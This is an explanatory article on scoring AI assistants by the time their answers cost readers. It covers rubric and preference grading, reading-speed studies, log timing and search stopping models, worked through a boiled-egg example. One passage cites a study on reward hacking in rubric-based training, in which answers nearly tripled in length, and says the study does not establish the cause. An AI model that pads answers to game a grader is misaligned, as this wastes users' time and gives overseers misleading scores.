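# Counting the reader's time when scoring AI assistants

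## How assistants are scored and why the reader's time is missing

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to reply to questions and requests in ordinary language. Developers, buyers and researchers compare assistants by scoring their answers, and two procedures are common. In side-by-side preference, a judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. In rubric grading, a judge checks one answer against a list of criteria and adds up the points. The judge can be a person or a language model, which is then called a model judge.

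Neither procedure accounts for the time a person spends getting the content out of the answer. An answer that states a fact in its first sentence can earn the same mark as one that reaches it after a page of preamble. Researchers who evaluate search engines met this problem long before chat assistants existed, and some of their measures count seconds of reading and estimate where people stop. A time-aware score for assistants likewise depends on the user's time as well as the answer's content.

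### Votes between two answers

The best-known preference score comes from a public website that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of the answers. The site reveals which models wrote them only after the vote. The site is now called Arena, and its help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (November 2026) describes the same steps. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry method, which is related to the rating system in chess. Each model gets a number, and the gap between two models' numbers predicts how often one would beat the other.

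Arena's *How It Works* gives voters little guidance, telling them to "dig into the responses" and to decide which one "best fits your needs". A visitor who finds an answer long-winded can vote against it, so the votes probably reflect reading time to some extent. But a vote records only a preference, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the visitor finished both answers or glanced at the opening lines. Arena can adjust its ratings for style, but this corrects for features of the text and doesn't measure anyone's time. When developers replace the visitor with a model judge, even the effect of impatience disappears, because a few hundred extra words only require a little more computing.

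### Points for criteria

Rubric grading splits the verdict into small decisions. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 12 research agents, assistants that search the web over many steps and then write a report. Experts wrote 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria for 203 tasks in Chinese and English, about 20 per task. One sample criterion, for an imaginary comparison of two subscriptions, requires the report to state that Plan A costs 20 dollars a month on a given date.

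Each criterion has a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects its importance to the request. A model judge marks each criterion as a pass or a fail. A task's score is the total weight of the criteria the report passed divided by the total weight of all criteria, and the agent's final score is the average over tasks. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 63.4%. To choose the judge, Wang and colleagues compared 11 set-ups with human decisions on 402 criteria. The one they chose agreed with the humans about 84% of the time.

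Reading time could affect this score only as another criterion, and the guidelines allow something close to that. If the user asks for about 100 words, the experts can write a criterion that accepts 80 to 120 words. Without such a request, a report gets the same score as one three times as long that passes the same criteria. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric scores generally as a weighted sum of separate yes-or-no verdicts, with no negative weights. More text can therefore add passes, and it lowers the score only if it makes the answer fail a criterion that a shorter version would have passed.

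Longer answers tend to score higher, but the evidence is mixed on whether rubric judges reward length itself. Across the 12 agents in the test by Wang and colleagues, longer final reports tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 would mean identical orderings). Yet one agent, Hy4 Preview, scored 49.7% with reports of just under 10,000 characters, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro wrote about 12,000 and scored 43.1%. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) varied length by asking two models for concise, default or detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios, and found that scores rose with length in both. Asking for detail also changed the content, so that experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

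*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to separating length from completeness. Within a single question, all six judges in the study scored longer answers higher. Between writers, mean scores barely differed, at 0.875 for three sets of answers averaging around 230 characters and 0.868 for three averaging around 520. The study attributes this to judges with a rubric rewarding the criteria an answer covers, and to the more complete answer to a question usually being the longer one. If so, the judges don't favor length itself. The scores also don't reflect the reader's time, although people reading the longer sets would have had more than twice as much text to get through.

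The gap matters more once a developer trains a model to raise its rubric score. In one such run, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, although the study does not establish that the rubric caused the growth. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) describes how wordy answers burden readers, who use up working memory filtering for the part they need, but it offers this as background and does not measure the burden.

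### Paid readers and everyone else

A score depends on how the judges read. Someone whose job is to rate answers has a reason to read them through, while someone who wants to know whether the eggs in the fridge are still good does not. Yilmaz, Verma and colleagues studied this difference in web search in *Relevance and Effort*. Search companies and researchers train judges to look for evidence that a document is relevant, and judges may spend a long time searching a complex document for it. Searchers tend to give up if they don't see such evidence quickly. A document can therefore be rated highly for information that most of its real visitors never find. Yilmaz and colleagues proposed that judges should assess effort as well as relevance, possibly as a separate label.

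The same caution applies when a benchmark's makers check their scores against people's judgments. Wang and colleagues had annotators rank whole reports from seven agents on factual accuracy, completeness and formatting. The human order matched the rubric order closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This agreement supports the rubric on those qualities, but it isn't evidence about whether the reports were worth the reader's time.

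Paid raters do not read everything. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, paid 300 people three dollars each for a tutorial and ten pairs of answers, and told them to read both answers carefully. The text was blurry until the rater moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record which words each person uncovered. Raters seldom skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. On average they paused on 55% of the words. Even attentive readers would pause on well under 100%, because people pass over words such as "the". The method may also have encouraged some of the skipping, since several participants in a pilot complained that the mouse slowed them down.

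In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use. They had 59 online workers choose topics they wanted to know more about and ask assistants their own questions, and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking. On average, the early part of an answer got the most attention. Some people read up to a point and then reread what they had seen, and others barely read the answer. These were still paid workers who had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, so people with no such obligation presumably leave sooner.

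### The same problem in search

Search evaluation has traditionally relied on test collections, which consist of a fixed set of questions, a fixed set of documents, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each question. In *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) describe the simplifying assumptions that made this practical, including that all relevant documents are equally desirable and that the relevance of one does not depend on the others. The classic measures follow these assumptions and count every relevant document equally. Precision is the share of results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. If four of ten results are relevant, precision is 0.4, whether those four are single paragraphs or fifty-page reports.

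Even this simple count implies a certain kind of user. In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2024) point out that precision can be read as a ratio of benefit to effort, for a user who examines ten documents, say, and gets something from four of them. Each document counts as one unit of effort. They trace the interest in effort back to 1968, when William Cooper proposed measuring how far a searcher must go down the results before the need is met. Later measures made their assumptions about the user explicit. In one from 2008, the reader moves from each result to the next with a fixed probability, and in one from 2009, the reader stops after finding a sufficiently relevant document. Both still treat every result as taking the same effort.

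In *Adaptive Effort for Search Evaluation Metrics*, Jiang and Allan used records from a search study to estimate that people spent 37.6 seconds on a highly relevant result, 23.0 on a relevant one and 9.8 on a non-relevant one. They then added these differences to the standard measures and compared the resulting scores with the searchers' own ratings of how well they had done, over 80 search sessions. Counting time brought the scores closer to the ratings for most of the measures that already distinguished degrees of relevance and gave less credit to lower ranks, but it moved plain precision, which does neither, further away.

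A more thorough change was to use elapsed time instead of position in the list. *Time-Biased Gain* (Clarke, 2013) presents a measure, developed with Mark Smucker, that accounts for document length, near-duplicates and the summaries on the results page. Long documents take longer to read, and the reader is more likely to have left as more time passes. The score is in units that are easy to picture, such as the number of relevant documents the user sees.

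Generated answers have no list of documents for a reader to go through, so Alaofi and colleagues suggest the principle that a response should cover as many "nuggets", or separate facts and points, as possible. This is close to rubric grading and also leaves out the reader's time. However, they add that language models have made older proposals for measuring effort easy to implement.

### Two answers about boiled eggs

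To illustrate the ideas from search, suppose someone asks an assistant how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, and a judge has chosen three nuggets. The direct answer, one week, is worth 1.0. An important exception, that eggs left out for more than two hours should be thrown away, is worth 0.6. A useful extra, that whole boiled eggs freeze badly because the whites turn rubbery, is worth 0.4.

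Answer A has 60 words:

> The eggs will keep in the fridge for a week, peeled or unpeeled. Any egg that has been out of the fridge for more than two hours since you cooked it should be thrown away, even if it looks and smells fresh.

Answer B has 400 words. It opens with how to boil and cool the eggs and gets to the one-week figure at word 150. It then gives advice on containers and fridge shelves, the two-hour exception, and the point about freezing, and ends with a friendly goodbye. The times below assume a reading speed of 240 words a minute, or four words a second.

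| | Value | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer complete | 1.0 | word 20, 5 s | word 150, 37.5 s |
| Exception complete | 0.6 | word 50, 12.5 s | word 300, 75 s |
| Extra complete | 0.4 | absent | word 380, 95 s |
| End of the answer | | word 60, 15 s | word 400, 100 s |
| Plain sum of values | | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The gain of a piece of an answer is the value a reader gets from it. If a score only adds up the gain, B wins by 2.0 to 1.6. If the three values were used as rubric weights, the method of Wang and colleagues would give B 100% and A 80%.

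The time cost is the number of seconds the user spends to get that gain. It includes typing the question, waiting for the reply, reading it and checking it, but reading time alone is enough to distinguish these two answers. Reading B to the end takes 85 seconds longer than reading A and adds the freezing advice, worth 0.4.

Many people will not read B to the end. Someone who stops after 15 seconds, the time it takes to read all of A, reaches word 60 without finding a nugget. A stopping model gives the probability that a reader leaves at each point in the text. These probabilities determine a discount, a weight between 0 and 1 that lowers the credit for later information. If half of B's readers leave before word 150, only the other half see the one-week figure, and the figure's average gain falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The exception and the extra come later, so their weights can be no higher than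 0.5.

How far B falls depends on how quickly people leave and on who is asking. Someone with two dozen leftover eggs and an empty freezer might be glad to have all 400 words.

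## How to estimate the time an answer costs its user

The comparison of the two egg answers included only reading time, at 240 words a minute for every user. A fuller estimate also includes the time the user spends typing, waiting and checking the answer.

Reading time is the easiest part to estimate from the text alone, by multiplying the number of words by the seconds each word takes. Choosing the seconds per word is harder. Two published figures differ by a factor of 14 because one is for people who read a text through and the other is for people who look at it just long enough to judge it.

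### From words to seconds

Researchers long took 300 words a minute as the normal speed of silent reading for adults. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) traced that number to its sources and found some of them weak. One researcher's influential table gave an average of 308 for ten skilled readers, who appear to have been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Larger studies that the same researcher co-wrote in the same period found rates between 190 and 265.

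Brysbaert combined 190 studies, which had 18,573 participants in total. The average reading speed in English was 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, and most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300. At 238 words a minute, each word takes about a quarter of a second. Anyone who assumes 300 instead will underestimate reading time by about a fifth.

Even the better average comes mostly from university students. In one study that also tested people from outside the university, the students read 248 words a minute and the others 218. Older adults and people reading English as a second language also read more slowly. Brysbaert included only reading for comprehension or pleasure, not proofreading or studying for facts, so the average probably underestimates how long someone takes to check an answer for mistakes.

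Some benchmarks report length in characters. Dividing by six gives a rough word count, because English words average about five letters plus a space. In the training run mentioned earlier, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. If those answers were ordinary English prose, they grew from about 350 words to 960, or from a minute and a half of reading to four minutes. Other languages need their own rates, because they use more or fewer words to convey the same message.

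### Searchers who skip most of the words

The search measure that Clarke developed with Mark Smucker uses far smaller numbers. As Balog and Zhai describe it, Smucker and Clarke estimated the time a searcher spends on a document of *l* words with a straight line:

> seconds = 0.018 × *l* + 7.8

One way to estimate the time a user spends on a document is to allow a fixed 7.8 seconds for deciding whether it is relevant, plus 0.018 seconds for each word. Both constants come from a user study. By this estimate, a 1,000-word document would take 25.8 seconds, while reading it through at 238 words a minute would take more than four minutes.

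At 0.018 seconds per word, a person would read about 3,300 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review that found people can't read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. The small constant makes sense if searchers skip most of a long document. Someone who reads at the normal speed but looks at only one word in 14 would produce the same figure.

The table shows both kinds of estimate for the egg answers. It also includes a scanning speed of 650 words a minute, which the reading researcher Ronald Carver proposed for people looking for particular words in a text. Carver also gave 450 words a minute for skimming, but Brysbaert found no evidence for separate speeds beyond reading and scanning.

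| Assumption | Answer A, 60 words | Answer B, 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reading, 175 words a minute | 21 s | 137 s |
| Average reading, 238 words a minute | 15 s | 101 s |
| Fast reading, 300 words a minute | 12 s | 80 s |
| Scanning, 650 words a minute | 6 s | 37 s |
| Smucker and Clarke's searchers | 9 s | 15 s |

With the searchers' constants, the extra 340 words in Answer B add only six seconds. A score based on those constants would hardly penalize long answers, which would be a mistake if people actually read the answers. But if a user scans a long reply for one number, assuming that they read every word at 238 words a minute overestimates the time they spent.

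People presumably read most of the words when following instructions for a medicine but not when looking for an opening time, so no single set of timing constants will suit every request. A benchmark could use a different number of seconds per word for each kind of question, ideally measured on people doing that task.

Length also doesn't fully predict how long people spend on a text. In Jiang and Allan's study, searchers spent almost four times as long on highly relevant results as on non-relevant ones, so people choose to spend more time on text that helps them. Balog and Zhai describe a later model that predicts the time spent on a document from many features, including its reading difficulty and the other results on the page.

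### Why some words take longer

Readers take longer on words that are long, rare or unexpected in context. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to it based on the preceding text. A word with a probability near 1 has a surprisal near zero.

Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, tested how much the type of text matters. They asked 100 people to read two passages written by GPT-4o, a bedtime story for a six-year-old and an explanation of an economic concept. The words appeared gradually on the screen. At each pause, the participant asked for a faster or slower speed, and the program adjusted it in smaller and smaller steps until the participant accepted one. People generally chose a lower speed for the economics passage.

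The size of that difference is hard to trust, because Xiao and Yang removed participants who chose a faster speed for economics than for the story. They treated this choice as a sign of inattention, but the rule also removes anyone who really preferred the faster speed for economics. This rule and a second check together excluded 21 of the 100 participants.

A second experiment, with 200 people and ten passages, gives better evidence on the degree of difficulty, though it also screened participants. The median speed people chose for a passage had a correlation of 0.83 with a standard readability formula and 0.96 with a language model's difficulty rating, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. These numbers are rough because there were only ten passages, but they suggest that a benchmark could automatically adjust the seconds per word for difficulty.

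Speeds varied at least as much between readers as between passages. In that experiment, a uniform speed of 6.0 words a second was fast enough for 65% of readers, but it took 13.2 words a second to satisfy 95%. That is almost 800 words a minute, so some participants were probably choosing how fast they wanted text to appear rather than how fast they could read it.

### Human articles and model rewrites

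If language models tend to use long or unusual words, a word count will underestimate how long their answers take to read. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* by telling GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles in its own words, keeping all the facts and attributed statements and adding nothing. The model refused four articles because of their content, which left 496 pairs of originals and rewrites.

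Cekini and colleagues estimated the reading times for these pairs with their own model instead of timing people. They used existing eye-tracking recordings, which show how long a reader's gaze rests on each word, including return visits. They averaged this time over all the readers for each word in a passage, then trained the model to predict the average from the text.

The training data covered 78,881 words from newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedic texts. The researchers tried eight types of model and chose the one with the smallest error on newspaper articles they had set aside. They then tested it on two sets of new texts, and its estimates of a passage's reading time were off by an average of about 8% on both. The average error was 15.0 milliseconds per word on further articles from the same newspaper collection, which people read at 192.8 milliseconds per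 word. It was 16.1 on passages from a separate study with 84 readers, who took 200.2.

The model predicted these averages for the news articles:

| | Human article | Model rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 511.2 | 496.4 |
| Characters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites took a little less time to read in total because they were shorter, even though each word took slightly longer. Their words were longer and less common, which tends to slow readers, but also easier to predict from context, which tends to speed them up. The more a rewrite shortened its article, the more the predicted time per word tended to rise.

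The number of words fell by 2.7% on average, but the predicted time fell by only 1.2%. Counting words would therefore make the saving look more than twice as large, though it was only a second and a half on a text that takes nearly two minutes to read. A correction of this size could change the order of two answers that are almost equally long, but it hardly matters for answers that differ in length as much as the two about eggs.

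The difference of 3.5 milliseconds per word is also much smaller than the model's typical error on a single passage. Averaging over 496 pairs can reveal a difference that small only if the model makes similar errors on both kinds of text, and Cekini and colleagues tested it only on human writing. If it misjudges the long but predictable words in the rewrites, the true difference could be larger or disappear. They say studies with human readers are still needed. Because the instructions were to keep the content the same, the comparison measures the effect of wording and not the time readers lose when an assistant adds paragraphs nobody asked for.

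### Typing and waiting

Composing a question can take longer than reading the reply. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025), participants took an average of 1 minute 36 seconds to write a prompt for a short programming task and 2 minutes 30 seconds for a long one. Pauses in typing made up 51% of that time on the short tasks and 38% on the long ones. The differences between short and long tasks were not statistically significant.

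Ordinary conversation is quicker. When people discussed politics with a chatbot in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), they typically took 30 to 45 seconds to write a message, and they spent more time per character writing than reading.

A question about boiled eggs might take ten seconds to type. If the user then waits one second, the total is 26 seconds for Answer A and 112 for Answer B. B takes about four times as long as A in total, compared with almost seven times as long for reading alone. Typing time also counts against answers that are too short. If a reply leaves out the two-hour exception and the user has to ask about it, the user has to type and wait again.

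Waits are usually short in simple chats. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) measured how long the first characters of a reply took to appear on screen. With streaming, which shows the text as the model produces it, the median wait was between 0.55 and 2.04 seconds, depending on the set-up. But in one set-up, 5% of replies took more than 20 seconds to start.

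Once the text starts to appear, an assistant normally produces it faster than the user can read it. Xiao and Yang put GPT-4o's output at about 45 words a second, and an average person reads four. An estimate for a streamed answer can therefore count the delay before the first words and ignore the rest of the generation time.

Some models work on a problem for a long time before replying. For *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which concerns a mathematical question about a machine-learning method, GPT-5.4 Pro took 64 hours to respond to 133 prompts, or about 29 minutes each. A user who does other work while waiting loses far less than 29 minutes, so the recorded response time is a poor measure of the time the user loses. An estimate has to assume how much of the wait the user could use for something else.

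### Checking

Some users also check the answer, which can take longer than reading it. A simple estimate multiplies the share of users who check by the time checking takes. Suppose one reader in five opens a source of 1,000 words. A reader who looks only for the relevant claim might take about 26 seconds, if they resemble Smucker and Clarke's searchers. Reading the whole source would take 252 seconds.

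Averaged over all readers, checking adds 5 seconds in the first case and 50 in the second. Answer A takes 15 seconds to read, so checking would raise its total time to 20 or 65 seconds. The one-in-five share is invented for this example, and anyone computing a real score would need to measure it.

People also have to judge text that comes without sources. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants wrote short essays with suggestions from an AI assistant and took about 31% of their text from it, but they saved only about 7.5 to 10% of their writing time. Interviews and observations indicated that one reason was the effort of evaluating the suggestions.

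### An experiment with slower replies

Users may experience a second of waiting differently from a second of reading, and adding up seconds ignores this. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) assigned 240 people in the United States to a fixed delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each of an assistant's replies. GPT-4o wrote the replies in every group, and they appeared at the same speed once they started.

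Each participant completed three tasks. Half of the groups created something, such as a slogan, and the other half gave advice, for example on a friend's plan to become a full-time artist. Participants could send the assistant as many messages as they liked.

With longer delays, people sent similar numbers of prompts and copied text about as often. The type of task mattered more, with an average of 6.2 prompts for creative tasks and 5.1 for advice. At those rates, a delay of 20 seconds instead of 2 added only about a minute and a half to two minutes of waiting to a session that typically lasted 25 minutes.

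People rated the assistant higher on some measures when it replied more slowly. On a scale from 1 to 7, its average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after delays of 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. For usefulness, only the difference between 2 seconds (6.19) and 9 seconds (6.44) was statistically significant. Neither ratings of clarity and trust nor reported workload differed significantly between the delays.

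About 27% of participants in the 2-second group said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed, about 45% said it had little or no effect on them, and 31% took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking. Only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive, although such comments were more common with longer delays.

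This is good evidence that satisfaction ratings can't replace measuring time, since people rated the assistant higher when it took more of their time. It is weaker evidence that waiting is harmless. The participants had no deadline and were paid for the session. The sample was also only large enough to detect medium-sized or larger effects, so smaller changes in behavior could have gone unnoticed. Tan and colleagues point out that people may be less patient at work, where a delay can hold up coworkers.

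### Getting times from real users

Clarke argued for measuring search in time partly because researchers can compare the estimates with data from actual users. For assistants, the easiest source of such data is the message log, which records when an answer appeared and when the user sent the next message. The gap between them includes the time spent reading.

The time between an answer and the user's next message includes everything else the user did. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of sessions with coding agents, found that 92.3% of total session time passed while the system was waiting for the user. Much of this came from a small number of sessions that people left open for hours or days, and the longest 1% of sessions lasted more than about 206 hours. An average of these waiting times would mostly reflect how long people left sessions open, rather than how long they spent on the answers.

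The usual remedy is to limit how much inactivity counts. *TraceLab* also reports figures with gaps cut off at one hour. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 authors wrote a report on climate change with an AI assistant, and their time records used a timeout of 15 minutes. The paper warns that this could still count some idle time as work, and that the records missed activities such as proofreading outside the tool. A 15-minute limit is very generous for a reply that takes 100 seconds to read, because a single coffee break can add several times the reading time, but a stricter limit would cut off slow readers.

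Logs also don't show when the user stopped reading the last answer in a conversation, because no later message follows it. This is common, since the typical session in *TraceLab* consisted of a single request. When the user does reply, part of the time before the reply was spent thinking of what to say. The political chatbot study measured the time from a message's arrival until the user began typing, so its median "reading time" of about 30 seconds includes both reading and thinking.

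A laboratory study can find out when users have finished with an answer by asking them to press a button. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of assistants that ask clarifying questions, people who were not asked one spent an average of 80.7 seconds on a response before opening the evaluation form, with a standard deviation of 60.4 seconds.

Variation on that scale makes small differences hard to detect. If a separate group reads each answer and the times vary as much as they did there, a study would need about 570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-second difference. For an 85-second difference, like the one between the egg answers, it would need fewer than ten per group. Having the same people read both answers reduces the number needed, because slow readers are then slow on both.

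Times like these are also lopsided, because nobody can take less than zero seconds but a few people take very long. Xiao and Yang found that the speeds people chose fit a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on one side. That tail affects the median less than the mean.

Scrolling adds some information about how far users read. For a shopping assistant, *SkillChain* (2026) counted an answer as fully read when the user scrolled to its end. A user can do that in two seconds, so the paper also recorded time on the page to separate careful reading from fast scrolling. Scrolling provides little information about short answers, which may fit on the screen.

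Gaze tracking shows more directly where people look, but it requires a camera and their consent. Mouse movements are easier to record, but they can substitute for gaze only on longer answers. Chang and colleagues found that the mouse and the eyes moved together closely on medium and long answers, where people had to move the mouse to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. When two answers were shown side by side, people read the left one faster than the right, so reading times from such comparisons may not apply to an ordinary chat.

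The remaining option is to ask users how long an answer took. Luo, Liu and colleagues, in *Does Document Relevance Affect the Searcher's Perception of Time?*, tested such estimates on 24 students at a university in China. They removed the clock from the computer and had the students put away their watches and phones. For each task, the students read two relevant and two irrelevant documents of about 300 words, then estimated how long they had spent on each. They tended to underestimate their time on the relevant documents compared with the irrelevant ones. The effect was small and varied between people and tasks.

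An error of this kind would make useful answers seem to take less time than they did. Yet when Luo and colleagues replaced the recorded times in a search measure with the students' perceived times, in a test they describe as preliminary, the scores matched users' satisfaction better. If the result holds up, recorded times are better for estimating how much time an answer takes, and perceived times are better for predicting whether the person will be annoyed.

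## How to model the point where a reader stops

A time estimate gives the number of seconds it takes to reach each point in an answer. A stopping model adds the share of readers who are still reading at that point.

Search researchers have proposed many stopping models. *Users Versus Models*, by Moffat, Thomas and Scholer, developed a framework that covers a large family of them. The framework is now called C/W/L, after the three quantities it connects.

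### Continue or stop

The framework treats reading as a series of decisions. A page or text is made up of items in a fixed order, such as search results, paragraphs or stretches of 50 words. The reader looks at item 1, gets whatever gain it contains, and then either goes on to item 2 or stops. The reader makes the same choice after each later item.

The continuation probability, Cᵢ, is the chance that someone who has just read item i goes on to the next one. The attention weight, Wᵢ, is item i's share of all the items that readers look at. The last-item probability, Lᵢ, is the chance that a reader stops at item i. Suppose 100 people open an answer with four paragraphs:

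| Paragraph | Readers who reach it | C | W | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Together these people look at 275 paragraphs, and 100 of those views go to the first paragraph, so its weight is 100/275, or 0.36. Anyone who knows one of the last three columns can work out the other two:

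> Cᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ / Wᵢ
>
> Lᵢ = (C₁ × C₂ × … × Cᵢ₋₁) × (1 − Cᵢ)

The product in the second formula is the chance of reaching item i, and the final factor is the chance of then stopping there. The chance that a person stops at paragraph 3 is therefore 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The average number of items a person reads is 1/W₁, which is 2.75 here.

These relations are useful because different instruments record different columns. A log may show where people stopped, which is L, while an eye tracker shows something closer to W. Using the relations also means assuming that people read the items in order and, because C can't exceed 1, that a later item never gets more attention than an earlier one.

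### Reasons to keep reading

In the simplest model, every reader looks at the first item and then continues with the same probability p after each one, so Cᵢ = p for every i. Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel used this model in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2008). With p = 0.8, 80% of readers reach the second item, 64% the third and 13% the tenth. If the list never ended, they would read five items on average.

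A value of p, the probability that a reader continues after an item, means little unless we know the item's size. If 80% of the remaining readers continue after every 50 words, only 64% continue after every 100.

Piwowarski, Dupret and Lalmas (2012), in *Beyond Cumulated Gain and Average Precision*, criticized the constant because it ignores what the reader has found so far. They argued that stopping should depend on how much effort readers are willing to spend to find the next useful item and how much they expect to need. Readers should be less willing to go on if they think little useful material remains, and should expect a longer search if they have found few useful items lately. They also cited evidence that people make up for poor results by looking further, until their expectations fall too low.

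INST, a measure that Moffat, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *INST*, describe in detail, gives the reader a goal. The reader expects to need a total gain of T, such as two useful pages. After item i, the amount still missing is Tᵢ, which is T minus the gain so far. The chance of continuing is:

> Cᵢ = ((i + T + Tᵢ − 1) / (i + T + Tᵢ))²

If a reader with T = 2 finds the first item useless, Tᵢ is still 2, and the chance of continuing is (4/5)², or 64%. If the first item has a gain of 1, Tᵢ falls to 1 and the chance falls to (3/4)², or 56%, so finding something useful makes this reader more likely to stop. Over a long list, the reader looks at about T + 0.25 items if all are relevant and about 2T + 0.5 if none are.

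Even so, reaching the goal doesn't make the reader more likely to stop. If every item has a gain of 1, i rises by one with each item and Tᵢ falls by one, so the chance of continuing is 56% both before and after the total gain reaches 2. The chance of continuing rises after a useless item, because someone who has read that far is probably persistent.

Neither model includes time, but information foraging theory does. It compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. An animal in a berry patch picks the easy berries first, and the rest take longer to find. According to the biologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, the animal should leave when it is finding food more slowly than it could expect to elsewhere. For someone reading an answer, "elsewhere" might be a follow-up question or another website.

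Azzopardi, Thomas and Craswell (2018), in *Measuring the Utility of Search Engine Result Pages*, turned this idea into a stopping model with two continuation functions. One depends on whether the reader has enough, and the other on how fast the gain is coming in:

> C(enough) = 1 − 1 / (1 + b × e^(R × (T − g)))
>
> C(rate) = 1 / (1 + b × e^(R × (A − g/k)))

Here g is the gain so far, k is the time so far, T is again the reader's goal, and A is the lowest rate of gain the reader will accept. R determines how strictly the reader applies these limits, and b sets the chance of continuing when the reader is exactly at a limit. Each function can have its own R and b. The overall chance of continuing is the product of the two functions.

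When R is zero, both functions are constant and the model becomes rank-biased precision. When R is very large, the reader stops as soon as the gain reaches T or the rate falls below A. With C(rate) fixed at 1, the model behaves much like INST.

This formula uses the reader's average rate of gain since starting, whereas Charnov's theorem uses the current rate. Suppose a reader gains 1 in the first five seconds of an answer and nothing afterwards. The current rate drops to zero after five seconds, but the average falls from 0.2 per second at that point to 0.1 after ten seconds. A reader who stops when the average falls to 0.1 would therefore read five seconds of padding.

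The models give very different results for Answer B about boiled eggs. The table splits the answer's 400 words into eight 50-word items and shows the share of readers who reach the item that completes each nugget. The last row uses the settings Azzopardi and colleagues chose for a casual web searcher (T = 0.2, A = 0.1, R = 10 and b = 0.25).

| Reader | One-week figure, item 3 | Two-hour exception, item 6 | Freezing advice, item 8 |
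|---|---|---|---|
| Constant patience, p = 0.8 | 64% | 33% | 21% |
| INST, T = 2 | 44% | 17% | 11% |
| INST, T = 1 | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| Foraging | 15% | about 0% | about 0% |

The foraging reader has a 39% chance of continuing after each item that contains nothing useful. The one-week figure then exceeds the goal of 0.2 by so much that almost no one reads on to the exception.

In Answer A, both nuggets are complete by word 50, so all four rows would show 100% for them, partly because of the assumption that everyone reads the first item. The settings come from lists of search results or are invented for the example, so the percentages are not forecasts. But they show that the choice of model can change the credit for a fact at word 150 by a factor of four.

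### A test on Bing's logs

Azzopardi and colleagues compared these models with records from Bing. They chose 1,000 popular queries from September 2017 and collected 673,376 page views from one week in October, all by English-speaking desktop users in the United States. The records showed what was on each page, what people clicked and how long they stayed. Paid judges rated the relevance of the linked documents.

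A results page has a main column and a right-hand column, so the researchers first had to put its elements into one reading order. They tried several orders and kept the one that best matched the clicks, though it fitted only slightly better than the others. In this order, people look at two elements in the main column, then one on the right, and so on. The researchers did not observe where people looked, so the test assumed that they read in this order.

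The researchers estimated the time for each element from how long people had been on the page before they clicked. For commercial reasons, they published only times relative to an ordinary web result:

| Element | Main column | Right-hand column |
|---|---|---|
| Web result | 1.00 | |
| Advertisement | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| Video | 3.91 | |
| News | 5.62 | |
| Fact box about a person, company or place | 8.91 | 0.45 |

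People spent about 20 times as long on a fact box in the main column as on one on the right. Boxes in the main column tend to be larger and more complex, but people also seem to ignore much of what is at the side. Layout may similarly affect how long people spend on answers that contain tables, images or boxes, and a word count would miss this effect.

To test a stopping model, the researchers took the probability it had given to the point where each person stopped, then averaged these probabilities over all page views. They also compared the model's predicted gain and time with the records. In the next table, an excellent result has a gain of 1, and one unit of time is the time people spend on an ordinary web result.

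| Model | Average probability of the real stopping point | Average error in gain | Average error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads one element | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Everyone reads ten elements | 0.00 | 0.65 | 7.73 |
| Constant patience, p = 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.60 |
| Constant patience, p = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| INST, T = 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.44 |
| Foraging, both functions | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
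| Foraging, C(enough) varies | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
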